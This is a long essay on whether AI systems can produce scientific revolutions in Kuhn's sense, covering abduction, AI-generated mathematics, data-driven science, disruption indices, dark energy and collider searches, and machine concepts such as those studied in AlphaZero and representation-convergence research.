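Zahavy thinks language models would fail the Einstein test for a more basic reason than their size. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Given the rule that metals gain weight when roasted, a chemist can deduce that a metal sample will gain weight. She can reach the rule itself by induction if she has roasted many metals and all of them gained weight. Abduction starts from a surprising result and guesses what would explain it, as Lavoisier did when he proposed that burning bodies take something from the air.

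Zahavy's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction.
2. Einstein could not have reached general relativity by induction, because Newton's theory had almost no errors to learn from.
3. He could not have deduced its axioms either, since deduction starts from axioms.
4. He reached them by abduction, when he imagined what a person would feel while falling or accelerating.
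5. Language models handle the words of physics without any experience of what the words refer to, so they cannot make this "jump".

Zahavy concedes that a model that started from Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the theory. He thinks a model could also search the literature for inconsistencies and find that Newton's physics conflicts with the constant speed of light. But he thinks it could not choose the right new axioms to remove the conflict. As a remedy, he proposes a simulated world in which a program can act and observe the results, for example by cutting the cable of an imaginary lift.

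The evidence that models lack abduction is weak. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models generally did worse on abductive tasks than on deductive ones, which shows a weakness but not an inability. Zahavy himself says that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a hidden rule from a few examples, requires an abductive leap. François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on the second version. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent, according to an ARC Prize result that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

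Zahavy's answer is that ARC does not test the ability to invent the situation that needs explaining, as Einstein did. But if that is the missing ability, it is much narrower than abduction.

Zahavy's second premise matters less once he allows that a model could detect a conflict between theories, since the conflict gives the model a reason to look for a new theory even when predictions are accurate. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) places real abduction at the point where a theory "can no longer afford to preserve its existing rules". This resembles Kuhn's idea of a crisis, but it fits general relativity poorly, because in 1907 most physicists saw no need to change Newton's law of gravity.

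The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. Zahavy supports it with Einstein's remark that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking. That is good evidence of how Einstein worked, but not of whether someone could reach the same idea another way. Published texts already stated that all bodies fall at the same rate, and many described what falling and accelerating feel like. Zahavy would need to show that these descriptions omit something the discovery requires.

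### Giving up the obvious answer

Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tried to define the jump precisely enough to measure it. In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, they gave models puzzles with an obvious answer, then added conditions that rule it out.

In their simplest case, an unknown set B lies between two known sets, each with a single element. An arrow leads from the first set into B, and every element of B has an arrow to the last set. With no further information, the obvious guess is that B also has one element. Shi and colleagues then add an operation t that acts on B and must meet four conditions:

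- Applying t twice puts every element back where it was.
- The element that the first set points to stays where it is.
- At least one element moves.
- B has at most three elements.

One element is too few, because t has to leave it in place and nothing would move. Two are also too few, because the second could move only to the first one's place, and applying t again would not bring it back. So B has three elements, and t swaps two of them.

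Shi and colleagues tested fourteen models on 259 puzzles. The models returned the excluded answer once in 13,300 attempts. Three of them gave the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials on the main set.

This is strong evidence that language models can abandon a default answer when they should. But Shi and colleagues point out that they supplied both the conditions and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein also had to come up with these. Zahavy can accept the result because he already grants that models can reason from given assumptions.

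### The mathematics of 2026

Zahavy aims his remedy at the physical sciences, but he says the jump is necessary in every field, including mathematics. Language models have since produced a large amount of new mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top hundred, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best year had four.

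One of the most surprising results concerns matrices, which are square tables of numbers. To multiply two of them, A and B, one calculates each entry of the answer as

Cᵢⱼ = Aᵢ₁B₁ⱼ + Aᵢ₂B₂ⱼ + … + AᵢₙBₙⱼ.

Each entry takes n multiplications and there are n² entries, so the ordinary method takes n³. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. By splitting a large matrix into four blocks, and those blocks into smaller ones, one can use his trick at every level. The number of operations then grows as n raised to the power

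log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81.

Later work lowered the exponent to about 2.37. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries to write down. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

The true value is 9/4. Andreas Maier describes the proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, from November 2026. OpenAI had published an AI-generated method with this exponent in October, and outside researchers re-proved it. The November paper proves that no method can do better. Doubling the size of two very large matrices therefore multiplies the work by

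2^(9/4) ≈ 4.76,

compared with 8 for the ordinary method and 4 if the expected exponent had been right.

The result overturned a common expectation without changing what "matrix", "operation" or "exponent" mean. A mathematician who believed in 2024 that the exponent was 2 could have understood the claim that it is 9/4, and can now say that she was wrong. By the test for conceptual change, the result is an addition, like the discovery of Neptune, although far fewer people had expected it.

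The count of solved problems has a similar limitation, because people had already stated every problem on the list in existing terms. Kuhn called solving such problems normal science, however hard they are. A theory that raised questions nobody had thought to ask would not appear in the count.

### New ideas and new concepts

People who have studied the new proofs find original ideas in them. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers who tested the orbit-predicting transformer, called the disproof a genuine conceptual advance because the system had introduced small new abstractions and had not simply searched by brute force. But he added that, unlike Einstein's leap, it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

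In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Both the problem and the standard of speed that the algorithm meets were old.

In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) replies to Zahavy that mathematics has no single kind of jump. Mathematicians may turn one of their own practices into an object of study, as Turing did with the work of a human calculator. They may also borrow a concept from science, as Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai did when they adapted entropy from physics, connect two distant fields, or find a new concept while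 trying to solve a problem. Gangloff expects that skill at one of these will not carry over to the others.

He also separates problems that call for an example from those that call for a new theory. By 1824 Niels Abel had shown that no formula using roots solves every fifth-degree equation. Some of these equations, such as x⁵ = 2, can still be solved with roots, while others, such as x⁵ − 4x + 2 = 0, cannot. No list of examples could explain the difference. Évariste Galois explained it by assigning to each equation a group, a set of ways to rearrange its solutions, and showing which groups belong to the solvable equations.

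In August 2026, Gangloff argued that AI systems had mostly produced examples, such as better constructions and faster algorithms. Later results fit this description less well. One is a proof that no method of matrix multiplication can beat an exponent of 9/4. That result covers every possible algorithm, so no example could establish it. In djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. But a proof about all algorithms need not contain a new theory like Galois's, so Gangloff could still be right that such theories are harder for AI systems to produce.

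It may be too early to look for a standard concept that came from one of these proofs. OpenAI released the 9/4 proof only on 24 November, and Galois's theory was not in print until 1846, 14 years after he died. Gangloff quotes Terence Tao's 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, in which he said that mathematics is moving from a shortage of proofs to an abundance. Tao thinks people still have to do much of the work of explaining results and deciding what later generations should learn. If an abstraction in one of these proofs becomes a standard concept, it will probably be because mathematicians chose to teach it.

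Mathematics is also an unlikely place to find incommensurability. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Anyone who introduces a new concept in Lean without adding an axiom must define it in terms the system already has, so a reader can always replace the concept with its definition, as with AI-Newton's concepts. Galois's groups can also be defined in earlier terms, because mathematicians already understood how to rearrange a set of solutions.

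Zahavy could reply that he defined the jump as a move to new axioms, and that a proof from the usual axioms is deduction, however inventive. By that definition, Galois did not jump either. If the word applies only to changes as rare as general relativity, a language model could transform most of mathematics without ever jumping, and we would learn little about its originality from its failure to jump. The results of 2026 show that language models can supply ideas that experts had sought for decades, but not whether a model could give up a kind that is assumed throughout its training text, as the follower of Ptolemy had to.

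## Whether data-driven research makes science resist revolution

Data-driven methods could protect an old framework in two ways. Researchers can adjust a flexible enough model until it fits results that ought to count against the framework. They may also concentrate on topics where data are plentiful, and so never look where the framework fails.

### Circles that fit any orbit

Ptolemy's epicycles are a good example of a flexible model, although the mathematics that explains their flexibility came much later. Let a complex number z give a planet's position on a plane, with its real and imaginary parts as the two coordinates. Mounting one steadily turning circle on another amounts to adding terms, so a stack of epicycles is

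z(t) = c₀ + c₁e^(iω₁t) + c₂e^(iω₂t) + …,

where ωₖ is the speed at which a circle turns. The size of cₖ is the circle's radius and its angle is the starting position. If the path repeats after a time T, one can choose circles that turn a whole number of times in that period, forwards or backwards. The sum is then a Fourier series, and the circle that turns k times has

cₖ = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ z(t) e^(−2πikt/T) dt.

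For any smooth repeating path, such as an ellipse or the outline of a horse, the error shrinks towards zero as one adds circles.

Suppose Kepler had kept to circles. Seen from the sun, an off-centre circle with one epicycle turning twice as fast comes close to Mars's true orbit:

z/a ≈ −(3/2)e + (1 − ½e²)e^(iM) + ½e·e^(2iM),

where a is half the long axis of the ellipse, e is its eccentricity (about 0.093), and M is an angle that grows steadily. At worst, the direction of Mars is wrong by nearly 8 arcminutes, about the error that made Kepler give up the circle. Two more circles, the larger only a third of one per cent as wide as the main one, bring the error down to about 1 arcminute once the others are slightly readjusted. Tycho could not have detected that. Astronomers before Kepler did not really pile up circles in this way, as Gingerich showed, but nothing in the observations of Mars's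 direction would have stopped them.

Mercury is an even clearer case. Newton's theory predicted how fast its perihelion should turn, so the extra 43 arcseconds per century were an anomaly. In an epicycle model, the orbit's turning slightly changes the speed of each circle, and astronomers have to take those speeds from observation anyway. An astronomer using this model would match Mercury's motion without learning that anything needed explaining.

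Researchers usually test flexible models on new observations to catch overfitting. A model with n circles needs this test because it can pass exactly through any n positions recorded at equal intervals, even random ones. But the test would not rule out circles as a model of Mars and Mercury, because these planets move regularly, and circles fitted to enough old observations would also predict new ones well.

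### Prediction without a crisis

Shalyt and colleagues see a similar danger in neural networks. They draw on the philosopher Mario Bunge, who objected that a theory relating only inputs to outputs has no "conceptual handles" that anyone could question or prove wrong. On this basis, they argue that such a network never goes through a crisis, because its users just retrain it. Google DeepMind's network GraphCast, for example, forecasts the weather without using the equations of fluid motion. If its forecasts got worse, engineers could retrain it on data from recent years, and the errors might disappear before anyone had asked what caused them.

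They also argue that AI in physics is repeating the history of physics in reverse. People first predicted eclipses from repeating patterns, then found formulas such as Kepler's, and later built theories on general principles. AI researchers began with programs like BACON that looked for equations, but their best-known recent successes, such as AlphaFold and GraphCast, make predictions without producing equations.

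The evidence for this trend is a set of prominent examples, and nobody has counted the other cases. Shalyt and colleagues mention recent work that does not fit the trend, including a formula for the concentration of dark matter and exact expressions that language models found for particle scattering. They attribute the trend to incentives and do not regard it as a law. They also accept that some subjects may have no simple theory. Opaque results may also be explained later. Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomials, and mathematicians later worked out the geometry behind it.

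The argument about crises is stronger, but it assumes that the network replaces the theory. An astronomer who kept Newton's theory alongside her stack of circles would notice that the circles predicted Mercury better. She would then know that the misfit was a regularity Newton's theory had missed, not an error of observation. Seismologists could compare the aftershock network with the Coulomb theory in the same way, even though, as Boge warns, nobody can simply read off what such a network has learned. A flexible model can therefore expose an anomaly instead of hiding it, provided scientists keep a stricter theory to compare it with.

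### Research where data are plentiful

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined how AI affects the choice of research topics. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published from 1980 to 2025, applied AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

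Hao and colleagues compared the range of topics in papers with and without AI. They represented each paper as a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured the spread of equal samples from each group. The AI papers were spread over a range 4.63 per cent smaller. Hao and colleagues also found that a topic's popularity and funding had almost no relation to how much researchers used AI to study it, whereas the amount of available data mattered a great deal. They worry that questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are scarce, will be neglected.

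The abstract attributes a 4.63 per cent shrinkage in science as a whole to AI adoption, but the figure compares two groups of papers from the same period. The AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so we can infer little from their narrowness about the range of the rest. Scientists may also have chosen AI because they already worked on data-rich topics, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish the cause.

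Hao and colleagues' findings about later work are mixed. Papers that cite the same AI paper cite one another 22 per cent less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. They take this as a sign that AI automates established fields, since researchers in a new field usually respond to one another. But the papers that build on an AI paper also cover 3.46 per cent more ground than those that build on other papers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI confines research to a few old problems.

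Other surveys of the literature also give mixed evidence. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) analysed 227 million works, found that those using AI were concentrated in fewer topics and relied more on conventional statistics, and concluded that there had been "limited epistemological transformation". *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, measured by combining novelty with citations. It also found that researchers who applied existing AI tools mostly combined known ideas in new ways, while those who adapted AI to their own problem introduced more new phrases.

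New phrases are a poor guide to new concepts in Kuhn's sense. Copernicus kept the word "planet" but changed which bodies it covered, so a count of new phrases would have missed this major change. Such a count would also include new names for old ideas.

Better tools can also supply data where there were none. Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that after AlphaFold's predictions became available in 2021, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins with a known structure. Biologists had been avoiding these proteins partly for lack of data, and some began studying them once AlphaFold supplied it.

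Most of this evidence comes from older and weaker AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises an economic model from other research. In that model, moderately capable AI encourages incremental work by making familiar research cheaper, and only highly capable AI leads scientists to pursue more novel ideas. This result is theoretical, but it is a reason not to assume that the pattern of 1980 to 2025 will continue.

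### What citations can show about revolutions

A field may also become harder to overturn simply because it is large. In 2021 Johan Chu and James Evans, a co-author of the study by Hao and colleagues, analysed 90 million papers. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, by an immunologist who finds the same problem in his own subject, summarises their argument that as a field publishes more, it becomes harder for new papers to gain attention and for scientists to challenge the accepted canon. If AI helps scientists publish much more, it could make this worse, though Chu and Evans studied the size of fields, not the use of AI.

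Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk made a broader claim in *Nature* in 2023. They reported that papers and patents had become much less "disruptive" since the middle of the twentieth century. Their measure, the CD index, depends on what later authors cite:

CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. Suppose that F = 6, B = 2 and R = 12. The index is then 4/20 = 0.2. It runs from −1 to 1, and a high score is supposed to mean that the paper made earlier work unnecessary.

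A paper with no references has B = R = 0, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers with that score in the original data. A software fault had left them out of the published histograms but not the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared. They also checked 100 papers listed as having no references in SciSciNet, a similar database, and found that 93 did have some. Such errors were more common for older papers, which made older research look more disruptive than it was.

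Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that SciSciNet was a poor choice. A fifth of the critics' sample was not research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides and several books by Dr. Seuss. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked, 48 were also in the database behind the 2023 study, which had recorded references for 45 of them. When Park and colleagues excluded everything without references from the critics' data, they still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

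*Nature* published the critique and Park and colleagues' reply in August 2026. By then the critics had softened their paper's title to "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", according to VUB, the Brussels university where most of them work. The softer claim seems about right. Errors in the data exaggerated the decline, but the reply is good evidence that those errors did not produce all of it.

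Changes in how scientists cite may explain the rest of the decline. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) showed that the index falls as the number of publications grows. In the example above, if R doubles to 24 because there are more later papers, the index drops from 0.2 to 0.125, even though the same number of people cite the paper for the same reasons. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Petersen's group found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. In any case, the decline began decades before most scientists used machine learning, so its existence is not evidence that data-driven methods caused it.

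It is also unclear whether the index measures anything like a revolution. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper with only three later citations to it or its references can score (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. When they recalculated a recent comparison of countries, Iraq and Nigeria came first, with more than half of their papers scoring above zero. Researchers there may simply be replacing international references with local ones. Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026), in *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?*, therefore combine disruption with impact and novelty. They tested the combination on patents by famous inventors and found that a high score on one measure could not make up for a low score on another.

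Even a perfect index of this kind would record only whom scientists cite. It could show that attention had moved from one body of work to another, as often happens in a revolution, but finding out whether the new work had changed how the science sorts things into kinds would require reading the papers and comparing what their terms cover. A revolution among twenty-five specialists would also barely change an average over millions of papers.

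### Dark energy in a galaxy survey

Kuhn thought narrow research could expose a paradigm's faults rather than protect it. An anomaly stands out only against exact expectations, so he thought that scientists who spend years on details that only their paradigm makes interesting were most likely to find where it breaks down. Large surveys allow this kind of work on a scale he never saw.

The most discussed recent example concerns dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. In the standard cosmological model, its density never changes, so w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, is exactly −1. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, has tested this by mapping more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie about 490 million light-years apart. Cosmologists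 can work out how the universe has expanded by measuring how large that separation looks at different distances.

The DESI team compared the standard model with one in which w can change:

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. In March 2025 the team reported that its map, combined with the radiation left over from the early universe and with observations of exploding stars, favoured a changing w. In one combination, w₀ was about −0.75 and wₐ about −0.86. On those figures w is −0.75 today, and when the universe was half its present size it was

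−0.75 − 0.86 × 0.5 = −1.18.

The strength of the evidence depends on which collection of exploding stars is used. The DESI team tried three, and the preference for a changing w was 2.8, 3.8 and 4.2 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce the lowest figure about once in 200 tries and the highest about once in 37,000. The Dark Energy Survey, which had supplied the data behind the highest figure, then recalibrated its data, and by late 2025 that figure had fallen to 3.2, or about once in 700. Particle physicists usually require 5 standard deviations before claiming a discovery.

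The discrepancy also depends on the choice of data, because DESI's map fits the standard model well by itself and conflicts with it only when cosmologists add other data. They chose the formula for w for convenience. No theory predicts it, and the simplest theories of changing dark energy do not allow w to fall below −1. Adding w₀ and wₐ is rather like adding two circles. If cosmologists had used this flexible formula from the start, they might have recorded −0.75 and −0.86 as two more measured quantities. The result is a possible anomaly because the standard model fixes w.

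If the result holds up, cosmologists will have to give up the cosmological constant, but they can already describe changing dark energy in their existing terms. Whether explaining it would require new terms is unknown.

### Collider searches without a set hypothesis

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider usually look for a specific particle that a theory predicts. They have also looked for any kind of deviation from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. In 2018 the team that runs ATLAS, one of the collider's main detectors, described a search that sorted collisions into more than 700 classes by what they produced. An algorithm then compared over 100,000 regions of the data with the Standard Model's predictions.

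When a search covers 100,000 regions, a deviation that chance produces once in 37,000 tries should turn up two or three times. The team therefore planned to treat any striking region only as a hypothesis and test it on new collisions. No region was striking enough to follow up.

Some newer searches use machine learning and need no simulation of what to expect. Physicists choose a narrow range of masses and train a network to tell the collisions inside it from those just outside, using other properties of the collisions. If there are only ordinary processes, the two groups look alike and the network learns nothing useful. If a new particle has a mass in that range, the collisions that produce it will differ from the rest, and the network can learn the difference without a description of the particle. The physicists then keep the collisions that the network scores as most typical of the range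 and check whether there are too many of them. ATLAS published such a search in 2020, and the team at another detector, CMS, later tried several related methods. Neither found a significant excess.

These searches can still find a new particle only if it has a fairly definite mass and the trigger has kept its collisions. Within those limits, the data could have contradicted the Standard Model but did not, which gives physicists a reason to keep the theory. The success of a stack of circles would give no such reason, because the circles would have fitted any planetary motion.

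## Whether a machine's concepts could be incommensurable with ours

When a network picks out unusual collisions, physicists can describe each one using concepts they already have, such as mass and energy. But a network might predict well by grouping things that no human science puts together. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. A program searches medical records, weather reports, court rulings and traffic data, and finds a factor that links some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor could be a known parasite, or it could match no word or phrase in any human language. In the second case, the program has what Cappelen and Dever call "alien content".

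Such a kind would cut across ours, since it would include only some birds and only some patients. This alone would not make it incommensurable with our kinds, because a bird in the group would still be a bird and zoologists could still expect it to migrate.

### Hard to read, long to translate, or only learnable

A machine's internal code may simply be hard to read. Suppose a network stores temperature T and pressure P, in suitable units, as

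a = T + P and b = T − P.

A machine might store temperature plus pressure as a, and temperature minus pressure as b. Neither number means much to a physicist, but (a + b)/2 is the temperature and (a − b)/2 is the pressure. SciNet's two internal numbers were likewise weighted sums of two familiar angles.

Other machine concepts, like those of AI-Newton, can be translated, but only at length. In one sense this is true of any network that works from human measurements. The network calculates its answer by simple arithmetic, so a chemist could define a new kind of gas as one for which a stated calculation, with perhaps a billion numbers in it, gives a result above zero. The definition would specify exactly which gases belong to the kind, but it would be almost useless because no one could learn from it what else to expect of them or why they belong together. Kuhn rejected "oxygen" as a translation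 of "dephlogisticated air" because the translation lost such connections.

People may be able to acquire some concepts only by learning to use them, as Kuhn learned Aristotle's. Cappelen and Dever call this "integration" and contrast it with "bridging", which means finding the nearest concept of our own. They suggest that people might learn an alien category from examples. They also argue, against Davidson, that an interpreter could recognise that a system sorts things intelligently even if none of her own categories matched the system's. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) recommends coining new words for machine concepts. On Kuhn's account, a new word would help only people who had also worked through examples of its use.

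People might be unable to understand some concepts at all. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the term "alien concepts" for these and conjectures, without argument, that AI systems have few or none that matter to their behaviour.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for ideas that people lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

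AlphaZero has a network that judges positions and a search that looks ahead from them. The network represents each position by a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose with worse sequences that it had considered. They then looked for a list of weights v, most of them zero, such that at every step

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻,

where z⁺ comes from the chosen sequence and z⁻ from a rejected one. The product v·z is a score for how strongly a position shows the concept. If the score stays higher along the chosen sequence, the concept may be the reason for the plan.

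This procedure produced many candidates, which Schut and colleagues filtered in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that showed the concept, then tested it on new ones. It had to learn more from these than from random positions. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They checked whether they could reconstruct v better from AlphaZero's games than from those of grandmasters. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

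Out of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would survive both filters.

The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find AlphaZero's move in about a dozen positions, four for each concept. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those positions, and finally tried new positions that involved the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept.

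| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 per cent correct to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, so in one continuation White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which players normally consider a bad trade, and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing after that trade. The grandmaster who studied this concept found none of AlphaZero's four moves before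 the lesson and two afterwards.

The improvement is encouraging but uncertain. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But they also report gains on eight concepts and losses on two, a spread that implies a standard error of at least 0.3. They acknowledge that the lessons may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. They also trained the program on random positions to control for general learning, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison.

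### Whether the grandmasters learned from exemplars

The lessons closely resemble the way Kuhn says students learn from solved problems. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them, much as Kuhn's student cannot fully explain how a pendulum resembles a falling stone. The new positions tested whether a grandmaster had grasped what the earlier positions had in common, since remembering the old answers would not help.

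However, by the test for conceptual change, the concepts are probably additions, because the grandmasters did not have to give up any of their old kinds. The same things counted as a bishop, a legal move or a win for them and for AlphaZero. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), suggests that the program differs from people mainly in its priorities, giving less weight to material and more to space and active pieces. In one position a grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because it left White short of material. This difference looks more like Kuhn's scientists weighing accuracy and simplicity differently than like Ptolemy and Copernicus classifying the sun differently.

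The study also cannot show how many of AlphaZero's concepts humans could not learn, because Schut and colleagues kept only those that another program could learn from examples.

### Whether separately trained models agree

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their internal representations become more alike and approach a shared statistical model of reality. If every capable network ended up sorting the world in the same way, people would have fewer unfamiliar classifications to learn.

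Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested a stronger version of this idea on text embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for the meanings of texts. Two models usually assign unrelated lists to the same text. The obvious way to translate between them is to collect many texts that both have encoded, like entries in a bilingual dictionary. Jha and colleagues did without these pairs. They took a million passages encoded by one model and a different million encoded by another, and trained a translator to meet three demands:

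- Its output should look like genuine lists from the second model, so that another network cannot tell them apart.
- Translating a list into the second model's code and back should return roughly the original.
- Texts that are similar in one code should remain similar in the other.

Jha and colleagues tested all 20 directions between five models. The translator's output was closest to the correct list, out of 8,192 candidates, at least 82 per cent of the time. In six directions the lists matched almost perfectly without translation, but in the other 14 the untranslated lists did no better than guessing. This is impressive evidence that codes which look completely different can share a structure. The method was less reliable on medical records, where the success rate was 100 per cent for some pairs of models and only 1 per cent for one. Training was also unstable, so they used the best of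 several attempts.

The result does not rule out the local incommensurability that Kuhn described. Two models might match on almost every text and differ only on a few connected terms, and an average over thousands of texts would hardly show the difference. Picking out the right text is also easier than translating it. A modern chemist could easily pick Priestley's report on dephlogisticated air from 8,192 passages without having an equivalent for "phlogiston".

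Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Some common measures compare the overall pattern of similarities among all the items. Even for unrelated models, these give a score that grows roughly in proportion to

d/n,

where d is the length of each list and n the number of items compared. Larger models use longer lists, so they look more alike. Researchers also often report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two models with 12 layers each offer 144 chances of a good match, and two with 48 layers offer 2,304.

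Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items to see how high a score chance would produce. When they corrected for this, the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared. Models still matched in which items were each other's nearest neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction for choosing the best layer can itself remove the growth in overall similarity, so the question remains open.

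Part of the disagreement is about what should count as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that convergence on a small sample is almost trivial if the conversion allowed between models is flexible enough. For example, if two models each describe three texts by three numbers, weighted sums of one model's numbers can normally reproduce the other's exactly, even if the numbers are random. Most pairs of models would fail a stricter rule that required the distances between texts to be the same in both.

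Agreement about neighbours is the most relevant finding for Kuhn, who thought people learn kinds by recognising similarities. But this agreement is not enough to show that two systems share the same kinds. Ptolemy and Copernicus would both have judged Mars similar to Jupiter, yet they disagreed about whether the earth was also a planet.

### The world or the data

Models could develop similar representations because the world has a structure that any good predictor must find, or because they learned from similar data. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) favours the first explanation. It compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, some of which receive strings of symbols and others the positions of atoms. Despite these different inputs, the models' representations became more alike as their performance improved. But chemists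 calculate much of the data for such models from the same quantum theory, so the models might be converging on that theory's description of matter.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) takes the opposite view. Language models with random, untrained weights scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. The paper concludes that the similarity left after training comes from shared design and the shared statistics of language. The 0.864 score shows that models can look alike before they have learned anything, but the drop after training does not show where the remaining similarity comes from.

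AlphaZero learned chess without human games, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its network. The likely explanation is that some ideas help any chess player, which supports the view that a shared problem can lead to shared concepts. Because the researchers were looking for human concepts, they could not have found out how much else the network contained.

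AlphaZero was given the complete rules of chess, but scientists have only the observations that someone chose to make. If astronomers in 1500 had trained a hundred different networks on their tables of the seven planets, the networks might well have agreed with one another, though none would have been given a row for the earth. Agreement among models trained on the same records is weak evidence that they sort things into the right kinds. It would be much stronger evidence if the models had been trained on observations that people gathered within rival frameworks.

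### A theory that nobody understands

If a machine produced a theory that predicted better than any rival, but no person could learn its concepts, the physicist Walker would not count this as a scientific revolution. In *The Death Of The Scientist*, she argues that science consists of descriptions that people can share, criticise and reinterpret. On her view, revolutions happen when the shared descriptions fail and a community makes new ones, while AI refines descriptions that people have supplied. She also cites David Deutsch's claim that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything a computer can. His argument starts from the fact that people and computers can carry out the same calculations. But someone could work through every multiplication in a network by hand without discovering what it had grouped together, so the claim about understanding needs further argument.

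Krenn, whose program found the unexpected arrangement of crystals, takes a different view of understanding. In the journal *Daedalus* in 2026, he and a co-author proposed defining aims such as understanding and curiosity without referring to human beings, so that artificial scientists could pursue them. Under such a definition, a machine might understand a theory that no person understands.

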